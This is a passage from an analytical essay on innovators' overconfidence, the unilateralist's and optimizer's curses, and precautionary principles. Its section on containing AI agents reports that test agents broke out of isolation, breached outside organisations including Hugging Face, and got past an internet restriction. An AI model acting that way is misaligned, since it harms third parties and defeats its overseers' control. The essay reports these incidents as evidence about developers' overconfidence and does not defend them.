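Adomdza's master's thesis, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, found a similar result. Optimism and the illusion of control, the belief that one can steer outcomes that depend largely on chance or other people, both influenced the decision to continue. Overconfidence again had no significant effect. The more time people had spent on an invention, the more they discounted the expert advice. Adomdza also worked on the 2007 study, and both studies sampled clients of a Canadian evaluation agency, so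 the thesis adds less independent support than a study by a separate team would have.

These results are awkward for the premise. The inventors were overconfident, and many of them ignored good advice, but their overconfidence did not explain why they ignored it. One possible reason is that a general-knowledge quiz measures the wrong kind of confidence. An inventor may judge her knowledge of rivers and capitals accurately and still be far too confident in her folding bicycle. Åstebro and colleagues accepted in their 2014 review that researchers need measures closer to the business itself. The effect of past spending fits another claim in Joy's essay, that the physicists at Los Alamos carried on largely out of momentum.

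Some of the inventors may also have known the odds and liked them. Of the 75 inventions in *The Return to Independent Invention* that reached the market, six earned returns above 1,400 percent. The average return on all 1,091 was 11.4 percent, better than a safe investment but worse than other risky ones over the long run. Someone who enjoys inventing might reasonably accept that, as other people accept the cost of a sailing boat. And advice to stop can have the opposite effect. The psychologist Tim Michaelis and his colleagues found that entrepreneurs became more committed to a business when somebody told them it would fail, according to AlphaGalileo's *Want Entrepreneurs to Work Harder?*

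The Canadian advisers judged the inventions better than many of the inventors did, which supports giving some weight to outsiders' views. But the advisers' centre had assessed almost 12,000 ideas, and a regulator of a new technology would lack that experience. For example, no one has a comparable record of whether new kinds of self-replicating machine escape control.

### Founders and executives

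Company founders are even more hopeful than the inventors' record would suggest. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. On average, they put their own chance of success at 8.1 in 10 and that of a business like theirs at 5.9 in 10. A third put their own chance at 10 in 10. Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner. Owners with little education, experience or capital were about as hopeful as well-prepared owners.

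Nesta's *Optimism and Entrepreneurship* attributes the gap between 8.1 and 5.9 to founders taking an outside view of businesses like theirs and an inside view of their own. They judge similar businesses by how such businesses usually do, but when they judge their own, they focus on their particular talents and plans and overlook the statistics. Similarly, a couple may know that many marriages end in divorce and still feel no need to discuss it on their wedding day.

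The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Most of the owners were not innovators, since 46 percent ran shops and about 30 percent had bought an existing business. They had typically been in business for a year when they answered, so they may have talked themselves into confidence after committing their money, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledged. The survival figures would also count a sale against a business even if its owner sold it at a profit.

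Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999) avoided some of these problems with an experiment, which Åstebro and colleagues describe. Students chose whether to enter a market in which earnings depended on their rank among the entrants. The experimenters assigned ranks at random in one version and by score in a trivia quiz in another. Significantly more students entered when ranks depended on the quiz. They correctly predicted that too many people would enter, but each expected to be among the winners.

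Whether people overplace themselves depends on the task, as Moore and Healy's theory implies. *Overconfidence*, by Collins, summarises later experiments in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. In China, researchers gave a similar test to 700 entrepreneurs and a control group. The entrepreneurs were keener to compete but did not overplace themselves on average, so perhaps they just liked competition.

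Swedish survey data from 1996 to 2009 even suggest that entrepreneurs can forecast better than other people. They were more optimistic about the national economy, but their forecasts were closer to what happened. Overprecise people may also innovate less. In another experiment reviewed by Åstebro and colleagues, students and managers ran an imaginary ice-cream stand and could adjust the existing products or try something new. Those who were most overprecise in a separate quiz experimented less and earned less, presumably because they felt sure they already knew what would sell.

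Overconfident chief executives seem to lead more inventive companies. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (2011), Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe studied large American companies from 1980 to 1994. They called an executive overconfident if he held on to options to buy the company's shares when he could have cashed them in at a good profit. His salary and reputation already depended on the company, so keeping the options suggested unusual faith in it. Companies with such executives obtained more patents, and the result held when Galasso and Simcoe gave more weight to patents that were often cited by later ones. Galasso said in U of T Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says* that he had expected managers' psychology to matter because innovation is risky.

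David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh found similar results for 1993 to 2003 in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012). They also used press descriptions of executives as a second measure of overconfidence. Overconfident executives invested more in research and got more patents from a given research budget, though only in industries where innovation was already common. Neither study proves that overconfidence caused the patents. An ambitious company might choose a bold chief executive, and an executive who keeps his stock options might be right about what his laboratories are about to produce.

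These studies support one part of the premise while undermining the conclusion that people draw from it. Confident people do seem to run some of the companies that invent most. But if their confidence makes them try things that a cooler head would have turned down, society gets useful inventions that it would otherwise have missed. That is a reason to leave them alone when a failure would hurt only the people who invested. It is no reason to trust them with a failure that would hurt everyone, and a count of patents says nothing about harm. (A later section discusses a separate problem, that when many people could take a dangerous step, the most optimistic of them may be the one who takes it.)

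### From money to danger

Most of this research measures innovators' confidence in commercial success, so it applies only partly to their judgment of danger. The owner of a new café may badly overrate its chances of success and still be sensible about gas safety. She may even take more care with the gas because she expects to be in business for thirty years.

Psychologists have found that overconfidence carries over poorly from one task to another. Li (2024) compared people's performance at forecasting baseball results, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks. Overprecision might be stable, but that depended on how the researchers measured it. An inventor's sales forecasts are therefore a risky guide to how well he judges the risk of an explosion. Optimism is more likely to carry over, because by definition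 it is not confined to one project, and optimism kept the Canadian inventors going.

Innovators may also make the opposite error and overestimate danger. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated the chance of unlikely harms, such as being hurt in a terrorist attack or dying within the coming year. An inventor who overestimates the power of his machine may overestimate both its earnings and the damage it could do. Joy was too optimistic about how soon molecular assemblers would arrive, and so he worried too much about their consequences.

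Some inventors underrate a danger even when they are the ones who will suffer. Franz Reichelt designed a parachute suit and got permission from the Paris authorities to test it on a dummy dropped from the Eiffel Tower. He wore the suit himself instead and fell 57 metres to his death. Marsden tells the story as an example of excessive belief in one's own invention, but people remember Reichelt because he was unusual. Showing that innovators as a group make this mistake would take more systematic evidence.

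Physicists provide some evidence that careful experts are overprecise even when they have nothing to sell. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff (1986) compared physicists' published margins of error with the values accepted later, and found that the margins were too narrow. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so his error was four times his margin.

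Physicists can estimate the random scatter in their measurements by repeating them, but repetition does not reveal a fault in the equipment or in the theory, such as the one that made Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age wrong. Such faults may be even harder to find in a safety estimate. Other laboratories will measure the speed of light again, but nobody will deliberately test a hundred reactors to destruction to check the designers' estimate of the risk.

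The space shuttle is a much better test of confidence about danger, because people had estimated the odds of losing a shuttle, and the shuttles then flew often enough to check those estimates. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

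The space shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011. Two ended with the loss of the shuttle and its crew, a rate of about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate was roughly right. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

The managers had the statistics for an outside view. A range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type the shuttle used as boosters, and found that 121 had failed. Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The managers set the statistics aside, as Cooper's business owners did, apparently because they thought their own rocket was different.

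Their past successes misled them too. The shuttle programme lost *Challenger* on its 25th mission. At a true risk of 1 in 68 per flight, the chance of getting through the first 24 safely was (67/68)²⁴, or about 70 percent. A long run of safe flights was therefore likely even though the shuttle was dangerous, so the managers could learn very little from it about the risk. By contrast, a founder who overrates her café can learn of her mistake from the empty tables.

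Officials even took a warning as reassurance. On an earlier flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a rubber seal in one of the booster joints. Officials called this a safety factor of three, since tests suggested that the seal would fail only if the damage went three times as deep. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seal to burn at all. He compared it to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, which nobody would call three times as strong as it needed to be.

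*Challenger* supports the premise only if the premise is about whoever decides to go ahead. The engineers understood the machine best and judged its risk well, but the managers had the authority to launch. Feynman was also unsure whether the managers believed their own figure or gave it to assure the government of NASA's success and keep the money coming. The passengers are in equal danger either way, but training people to make better forecasts will not help if they already know the true odds and are hiding them.

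### Confidence in containing AI agents

Whenever frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test a system that might do damage, they assume it will stay inside the test. Several incidents in 2026 involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, showed that this assumption could be wrong.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August by the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July,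 and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The tests were misconfigured, so the models could reach real systems.

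A wrong assumption isn't always overconfident. If a developer thought that one test in fifty might leak and ran hundreds, a few leaks would be about what it expected. People also hear about the tests that went wrong but not the many that presumably didn't. One can calculate the overconfidence for the shuttle, but not for these developers without knowing how many tests they ran and what odds of a leak they would have given beforehand.

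But the delays suggest that the developers were overconfident. Developers who seriously expected a leak would have watched for it, yet OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended. OpenAI had strengthened its controls by August, but on 20 September an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused much of its work on its most capable models in response, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A second failure after repairs is harder to attribute to bad luck than the first.

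Forecasts of AI progress seem to count against the claim that innovators are overconfident, because experts expected too little progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, AI experts gave on average an 8.6 percent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute judged from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

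But underestimating what a technology can do is also a risk. A man who underestimates how high his dog can jump will build too low a fence, and a developer who underestimates his agents may build a test that they can escape from. Modesty about progress can therefore cause the same accident as overconfidence about safety. The experts may also have been overprecise, that is, too sure of their low estimates.

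Replacing the experts with more detached judges would not have helped in this case. The tournament also included superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, most of whom did not work on AI. They gave the gold medal a 2.3 percent chance, so they were further off than the experts.

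## Why the most optimistic of many actors decides

Even if no innovator were overconfident, a group of them could still go ahead with bad ideas too often. Suppose five siblings each wonder whether to surprise their father with a puppy. Four decide that he would hate it, but the fifth decides that he would love it and buys one. The result depends only on the most optimistic sibling.

When any one of several actors can take a step alone, it gets taken too often, because the actor who most overrates it decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The problem doesn't depend on greed or bias, since they assume that every actor wants what is best for everyone and is as likely to underrate the step as to overrate it.

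One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits before him, but Bostrom and colleagues do not show that any of them considered it and decided against it. Austin may have been the only person who considered it, rather than the most optimistic of many.

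### How the number of actors matters

Let *V* be a project's true value to the world, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each actor estimates *V* with some error. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 1 of *V*. An actor goes ahead if her estimate is above zero.

Suppose *V* is −1. An actor approves the project only if she overrates it by more than 1, and the chance *p* of that is about 16 percent. If *N* actors make independent estimates, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

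1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

That is about 58 percent with 5 actors, 82 percent with 10 and 99 percent with 25. A larger group usually has a more extreme optimist in it, even though nobody's judgement gets worse as the group grows. The average of 25 estimates will probably be close to the truth, while the highest will typically be about 2 above it.

Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The person who pays the most for a house is often someone who overvalued it because they didn't notice the damp. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* describes an experiment in which winners were more likely to overpay when there were more bidders or when the value of the prize was more uncertain. Uncertainty matters especially for inventions, because a machine that nobody has used is very hard to value.

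### Shared information and shared mistakes

The actors' errors are rarely independent. Engineers in the same field read the same journals and textbooks, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The table gives the chance that at least one actor goes ahead with the project worth −1. "Half shared" means a correlation of 0.5 between any two actors' errors.

| Actors | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
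|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| 25 | 99% | 69% | 16% |

If everyone makes exactly the same error, 25 actors are no more dangerous than one, but consulting more people doesn't help either. If five actors with independent errors act on the average of their estimates, they wrongly approve the project only about 1 percent of the time. This rises to about 10 percent if their errors are half shared, and to 16 percent, the same as for a single actor, if their errors are fully shared. A panel of any size would have approved CFCs in 1930, because all its members would have lacked the same knowledge.

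Sharing information works better when it makes each actor's estimate more accurate. If the five actors halved their errors by exchanging data, each would wrongly approve about 2 percent of the time. The chance that at least one did so would fall from 58 percent to 11 percent, even if their remaining errors were independent.

### How actors can correct for the curse

Under Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity, actors should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. The most obvious way to do this is to talk. One of the siblings might know that their father is allergic to dogs and could tell the others. But this works only if the actors can find each other and safely exchange what they know. In another of the paper's examples, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air and must decide whether to publish. They cannot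 consult every expert without giving away the secret. Even people who share all their information may still disagree.

An actor who cannot talk to the others can still ask whether she would go ahead if she knew that everyone else had declined, since her decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious this should make her, assuming that good and bad projects are equally common and that projects vary in value about as much as the estimates err. With two actors, each should require an estimated value above 0.54, and with four, each should require an estimate above 1.

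With four actors, this higher threshold reduces the chance that someone wrongly goes ahead with the project worth −1 from about 50 percent to 9 percent. However, all four will also turn down a project worth +1 about 6 percent of the time, which would otherwise almost never happen. To set the right threshold, an actor needs to know roughly how many others there are, how large their errors usually are and whether they are being equally careful.

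The reasoning can also become circular. If the others are silent only because they are reasoning the same way, she learns nothing about the project from their silence and may as well trust her own judgement. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an essay on the game theory of the problem, considers a case in which each scientist has either a favourable or an unfavourable impression of a risky paper. The solution is for those with a favourable impression to leave the decision partly to chance.

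Suppose there are 15 scientists, the paper is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each scientist's impression of it is right three times in four. If everyone with a favourable impression publishes, a harmful paper comes out 99 percent of the time. If each of them instead publishes with a probability of about 15 percent, as the theory recommends, a harmful paper comes out about 43 percent of the time and a good one stays unpublished about 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would reduce both errors to under 2 percent.

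People sometimes make this adjustment. The essay cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, who found that companies in federal auctions were impressively rational in their bidding. But a company that bids regularly can learn from overpaying, while the inventor of a dangerous machine may get no such practice.

Deferring to the group requires less calculation. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought", so the puppy's supporter can keep believing that his father needs a dog. Even arbitrarily letting the tallest person decide would bring the chance of wrong approval back to 16 percent, and a majority vote among five would cut it to 3 percent. If the actors can't vote, each can imagine how a vote would go, though people often overestimate how many others agree with them.

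### Choosing among projects

A developer working alone can make a similar mistake by comparing several projects and choosing the one that looks best. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The option that looks best often does so partly because the developer has overrated it.

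If three options are equally good and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. With 30 options it is about 2 too high, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then needs less luck to come top. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 for three options whose true values are 1 apart, and 0.07 if they are 3 apart.

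Even if the developer chose the best of the three designs, all three may have been worse than doing nothing. If three designs are each really worth −1, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one looks worthwhile, the same as if three developers had considered one design each. If five developers consider three designs each, the chance rises to about 93 percent, assuming all errors are independent.

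Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what you would have expected beforehand, much as Moore and Healy's student did with her quiz score. Suppose the values of similar projects have averaged −1 and have varied about as much as the estimates err. The adjusted figure is then halfway between −1 and the new estimate. A project estimated at +0.6 comes out at −0.2, so the developer should drop it.

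These adjustments work well when there are plenty of earlier results to compare with. Mudd (2026) describes one in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that reduced bias better than existing methods, both in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta. The first developer of a new kind of machine has no such results and must guess what is normal, and an optimist will guess too high.

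### Who joins a project

People often choose to work on projects they already believe are safe and worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 engineers independently assess a project whose true value is −1. About 159 will approve of it, and they will value it at about +0.5 on average. A company that recruits only from this group will have a staff who all think the project is good, but their agreement is no evidence that it is.

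Bostrom and colleagues see a similar problem with votes among those able to act. Some people never acquired the means to take a step because they thought it was a bad idea, so a vote would leave out the people most likely to object. This is plausible, but they argue the point without measuring how often it happens.

Fear can also bring people into a project. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out he confided in colleagues, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. His departure made the remaining scientists slightly more favourable to the project on average, without changing anyone's mind. Rotblat's case shows that doubters can leave a project after it starts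 as well as decline to join it, but one case cannot show whether projects usually attract more believers than worriers.

### When anyone can block

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when every actor has a veto. Suppose a project is worth +1 and any one of five people can stop it. If each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 58 percent chance that somebody blocks it. That chance rises to 82 percent with 10 people and 99 percent with 25.

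In the United Nations Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Some vetoes protect the interests of the country that casts them. Bostrom and colleagues think others may reflect sincere disagreement about what would be best. The theory covers only this second kind, where a veto can be an honest mistake about the common good.

Economists had studied this trade-off decades earlier. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares a company where either of two people can approve a project with one where both must. If each independently approves with probability *p*, the chance of approval is *p*(2 − *p*) in the first company and *p*² in the second. The first company accepts more bad projects and the second rejects more good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) finds the same trade-off in committees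 of a fixed size, where requiring more votes for approval blocks more bad projects but also more good ones.

For five actors with independent errors, the trade-off looks like this:

| Approvals needed | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

### Designing approval rules

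A simple majority is the best rule if approving a bad project and rejecting a good one are equally common and equally serious mistakes. Suppose instead that approving a bad project is more harmful, while each actor still judges correctly 84 percent of the time. Requiring four approvals is then better than requiring three once that mistake is more than about five times as harmful as the other. Giving everyone a veto is worthwhile only when it is about 150 times as harmful, so this rule suits projects that could cause a plague but not ordinary inventions such as a new kind of bicycle.

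Requiring approval for everything would also stop people who were right when the majority thought them wrong. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They replied that people may remember the successes of lone rebels better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* answers that this pressure persists, since dissenters still lose funding and promotions. It adds that a general rule against acting alone would increase the pressure.

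Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, usefully narrows the rule. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later tests exist to catch them. Markets also benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where there may be no later check to catch a mistake. Approval is therefore most useful just before an irreversible step, such as releasing an organism or publishing a recipe.

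The people who approve that step should include some who did not choose to work on the project. That is difficult when the danger is a secret, because outsiders cannot judge the airborne HIV without learning about it. A few trusted outsiders could perhaps review it, at some risk of a leak.

An approval rule must also bind everyone who can act. National laws may only move the problem to the international level, because the country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to allow it. Suppose that ten actors could go ahead with the project worth −1 and five of them agree to follow their own majority vote. The chance that somebody goes ahead falls from 82 percent to 59 percent, and nearly all the remaining danger comes from the five who did not join.

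## How to choose when an error cannot be undone

Even a well-chosen panel needs a way to weigh a large benefit against a small chance of disaster. Engineers made steam boilers safer by studying the ones that burst, but nobody can learn that way from an irreversible catastrophe.

### How small risks add up

A risk that seems acceptable once may be unacceptable if taken repeatedly. If each of *n* independent attempts carries a chance *r* of ruin, the chance of ruin at some point is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, the same formula that gives the chance that at least one of several actors goes ahead. At a 1 percent risk per attempt, the chance of ruin is about 10 percent after 10 attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300.

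Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, based a rule for dangerous inventions on this arithmetic. They point out that anyone who accepts a small risk because it is a one-off has just as good a reason to accept the next one. If each attempt carries a one in 10,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin reaches 63 percent after 10,000 attempts. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

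That goes too far, because the risks may shrink. If the first risk is 1 percent and each later one is half the one before, the total risk never reaches 2 percent, however many risks people take.

The risks may also share a cause. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a newly discovered kind of mushroom is deadly. Someone who eats it at 100 meals still runs a 1 percent risk, because if the first meal is safe, the rest will be too. Someone who tries 100 different kinds, each with its own 1 percent chance of being deadly, runs a 63 percent risk. A series of new inventions is more like trying the 100 different kinds, while repeating a physics experiment is more like eating the same kind again.

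Repetition also exposes a weakness in a common method of choosing under risk, which is to pick the option with the highest expected value. This is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything he owns on a bet that doubles his money nine times in ten and otherwise leaves him with nothing. Every bet raises his expected fortune by 80 percent, so if he cares only about that, he will keep betting. After 20 rounds his expected fortune is more than 127,000 times what he started with, but there is an 88 percent chance that he has nothing. He could perhaps borrow money and start again, but humanity would have no outside help to recover from a comparable loss.

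### Jonas and the heuristics of fear

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology calls for a new ethics because its effects can reach the whole planet and people not yet born, and past experience is a poor guide to those effects. He thought that because people's power has outrun their foresight, they should give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of success whenever humanity's existence is at stake. He wrote that nobody may gamble with the "existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books).

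Jonas also recommended using fear to discover what matters, which he called a "heuristics of fear". A family that smells smoke at night soon learns which possessions it would carry out of the house. Similarly, people may learn what they have a duty to protect by imagining the loss of humanity. But fear is a poor way to estimate how likely that loss is, since people tend to overestimate the chance of rare harms.

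Jonas's better argument for giving priority to the bad forecast is that wrongly believing it is easier to correct. People who wrongly expect disaster lose the benefits of an invention but can change their minds later, a chance they may not get if they wrongly expect success. Poor foresight alone does not justify this priority, because it makes gloomy predictions as unreliable as hopeful ones.

This argument assumes that the benefits can wait, which is true for humanity as a whole but not for a patient who dies in the meantime. It also assumes that restraint is safe, but a natural plague or an asteroid could end humanity too, and the abandoned invention might have stopped it. If both going ahead and holding back could lead to extinction, Jonas's rule favours neither, and people still have to compare the probabilities.

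The rule also needs a test of which forecasts to take seriously, or anyone could stop an invention by imagining a disaster. Jeroen Hopster writes that philosophers have proposed such a test under several names. Henry Shue called it an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Stephen Gardiner limited precaution to "realistic outcomes".

Jonas's word "essence" raises a dispute that no forecast can settle. If technology took people beyond their biological limits, as More hoped it would, Jonas might have considered that a loss of humanity even if everyone survived.

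Critics have accused Jonas of favouring an authoritarian state because he considered whether stopping an ecological crisis might require tyranny and even deception. His defenders read this as a warning meant to frighten people into changing while they could still do so freely.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball through luck, not care, and that they cannot put a ball back once it is drawn.

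He illustrates the danger with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. If a government had banned physics without giving a reason, some physicists would have guessed it. No government could have removed all the world's glass and metal either.

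Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

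Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

- **Destruction becomes too easy.** If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. If the same work produced a germ that could kill billions, a single group would be enough.
- **Powerful states gain a reason to attack.** If missile submarines were easy to find, the country that struck first could destroy its enemy's weapons, and each side would fear waiting.
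- **Many people each do a little damage.** Ordinary driving and farming could have devastated civilisation if the climate had been sensitive enough to warm by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3.
- **The invention has a hidden danger.** Everyone cooperates and means well, but a particle accelerator makes a strangelet that consumes the planet.

Only the last of these depends directly on poor foresight. In the others, people might know exactly what the technology does and still be unable to stop each other from using it.

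Bostrom favours restraint on particular technologies, such as discouraging research into enriching uranium with lasers. He also wants protective inventions to arrive before the dangerous ones they protect against. He rejects giving up technology in general because he considers it unrealistic and thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe.

He estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. Devastating the world with a new weapon might take one person, a hundred or ten thousand. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if there were enough of them before and too few afterwards.

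General protection against such weapons would therefore require what Bostrom calls preventive policing, watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack while somebody is still preparing it. He imagines everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Computers would analyse the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

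To prevent wars and global pollution, he looks to global governance, meaning an authority strong enough to make states comply. Some dangers would require both remedies, because a plague could start in the one country that refused to monitor its people.

The police would have to stop almost every attempt. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people each made one attempt, and a single success would end civilisation, police who stopped 99.9 percent of attempts would almost certainly fail. To keep the chance of any success below 1 percent, they could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

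Neither remedy would do much about a hidden danger, because law-abiding physicists and cooperating governments would still switch on the accelerator. Extra caution might help, but Bostrom considers it weak protection because less careful people may soon get the same technology.

### Whether the remedies are also dangerous

A government able to stop every attack could use the same power to stop every protest. Bostrom acknowledges this, noting that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government with a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that even if officials used such a system lawfully for years, it would be hard to dismantle and would be available to whoever took power later.

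Bostrom replies that waiting is dangerous too. A black ball might give only hours or days of warning, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build it early, leave it mostly unused and require several independent bodies to agree before anyone switched it on. He adds that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a cruder one from being built in a panic. He thinks the protection might be worth it even if the system made tyranny more likely, though he gives no overall verdict.

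He makes a good point about panic, because after a few cities had been destroyed, frightened people would probably accept almost anything. But somebody could seize a permanent system in any year, and that risk adds up, which is a reason not to build one. If the chance were 1 percent a year, the chance of a seizure within a century would be 63 percent.

Bostrom also weakens his case by counting the death of 15 percent of humanity as devastation. Such a disaster would be terrible, but the survivors could rebuild, whereas a tyranny that heard every conversation might last indefinitely. Total surveillance is therefore easier to justify as protection from weapons that could kill everyone than as protection from everything he counts as devastation.

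He suggests starting with smaller measures, which carry much less of this danger. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so people would not need their own machines.

### Weak and strong precaution

Many governments have adopted some form of the precautionary principle. Scholars often credit Jonas with its theoretical foundation, and *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) discusses the connection. But German environmental policy already included a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, by the mid-1970s, before Jonas's book appeared.

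In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein separates weak versions of the principle from strong ones. According to him, the weak versions mean only that governments need not wait for proof. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A strong version requires restrictions whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the restrictions are expensive. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, comes closer to a strong version because it covers any threat of harm, serious or not, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

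Sunstein also reports a finer division by Richard Stewart. Applied to a new weedkiller that might be harmful, Stewart's four versions would work like this:

- **Nonpreclusion:** the government may restrict it before the evidence is complete.
- **Margin of safety:** farmers must stay well below the dose at which harm appears.
- **Best available technology:** farmers must use the safest equipment, unless its supporters show that there is no appreciable risk.
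- **Prohibition:** nobody may use it at all, unless its supporters show that there is no appreciable risk.

Sunstein accepts the weak versions as sensible, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will catch fire. He objects to the strong version because it forbids every option, including restraint. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but denies them good ones. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can make local waterworks so expensive to run that people dig wells containing even more arsenic. In each case the restriction creates a possible risk to health, so the strong version forbids the restriction too.

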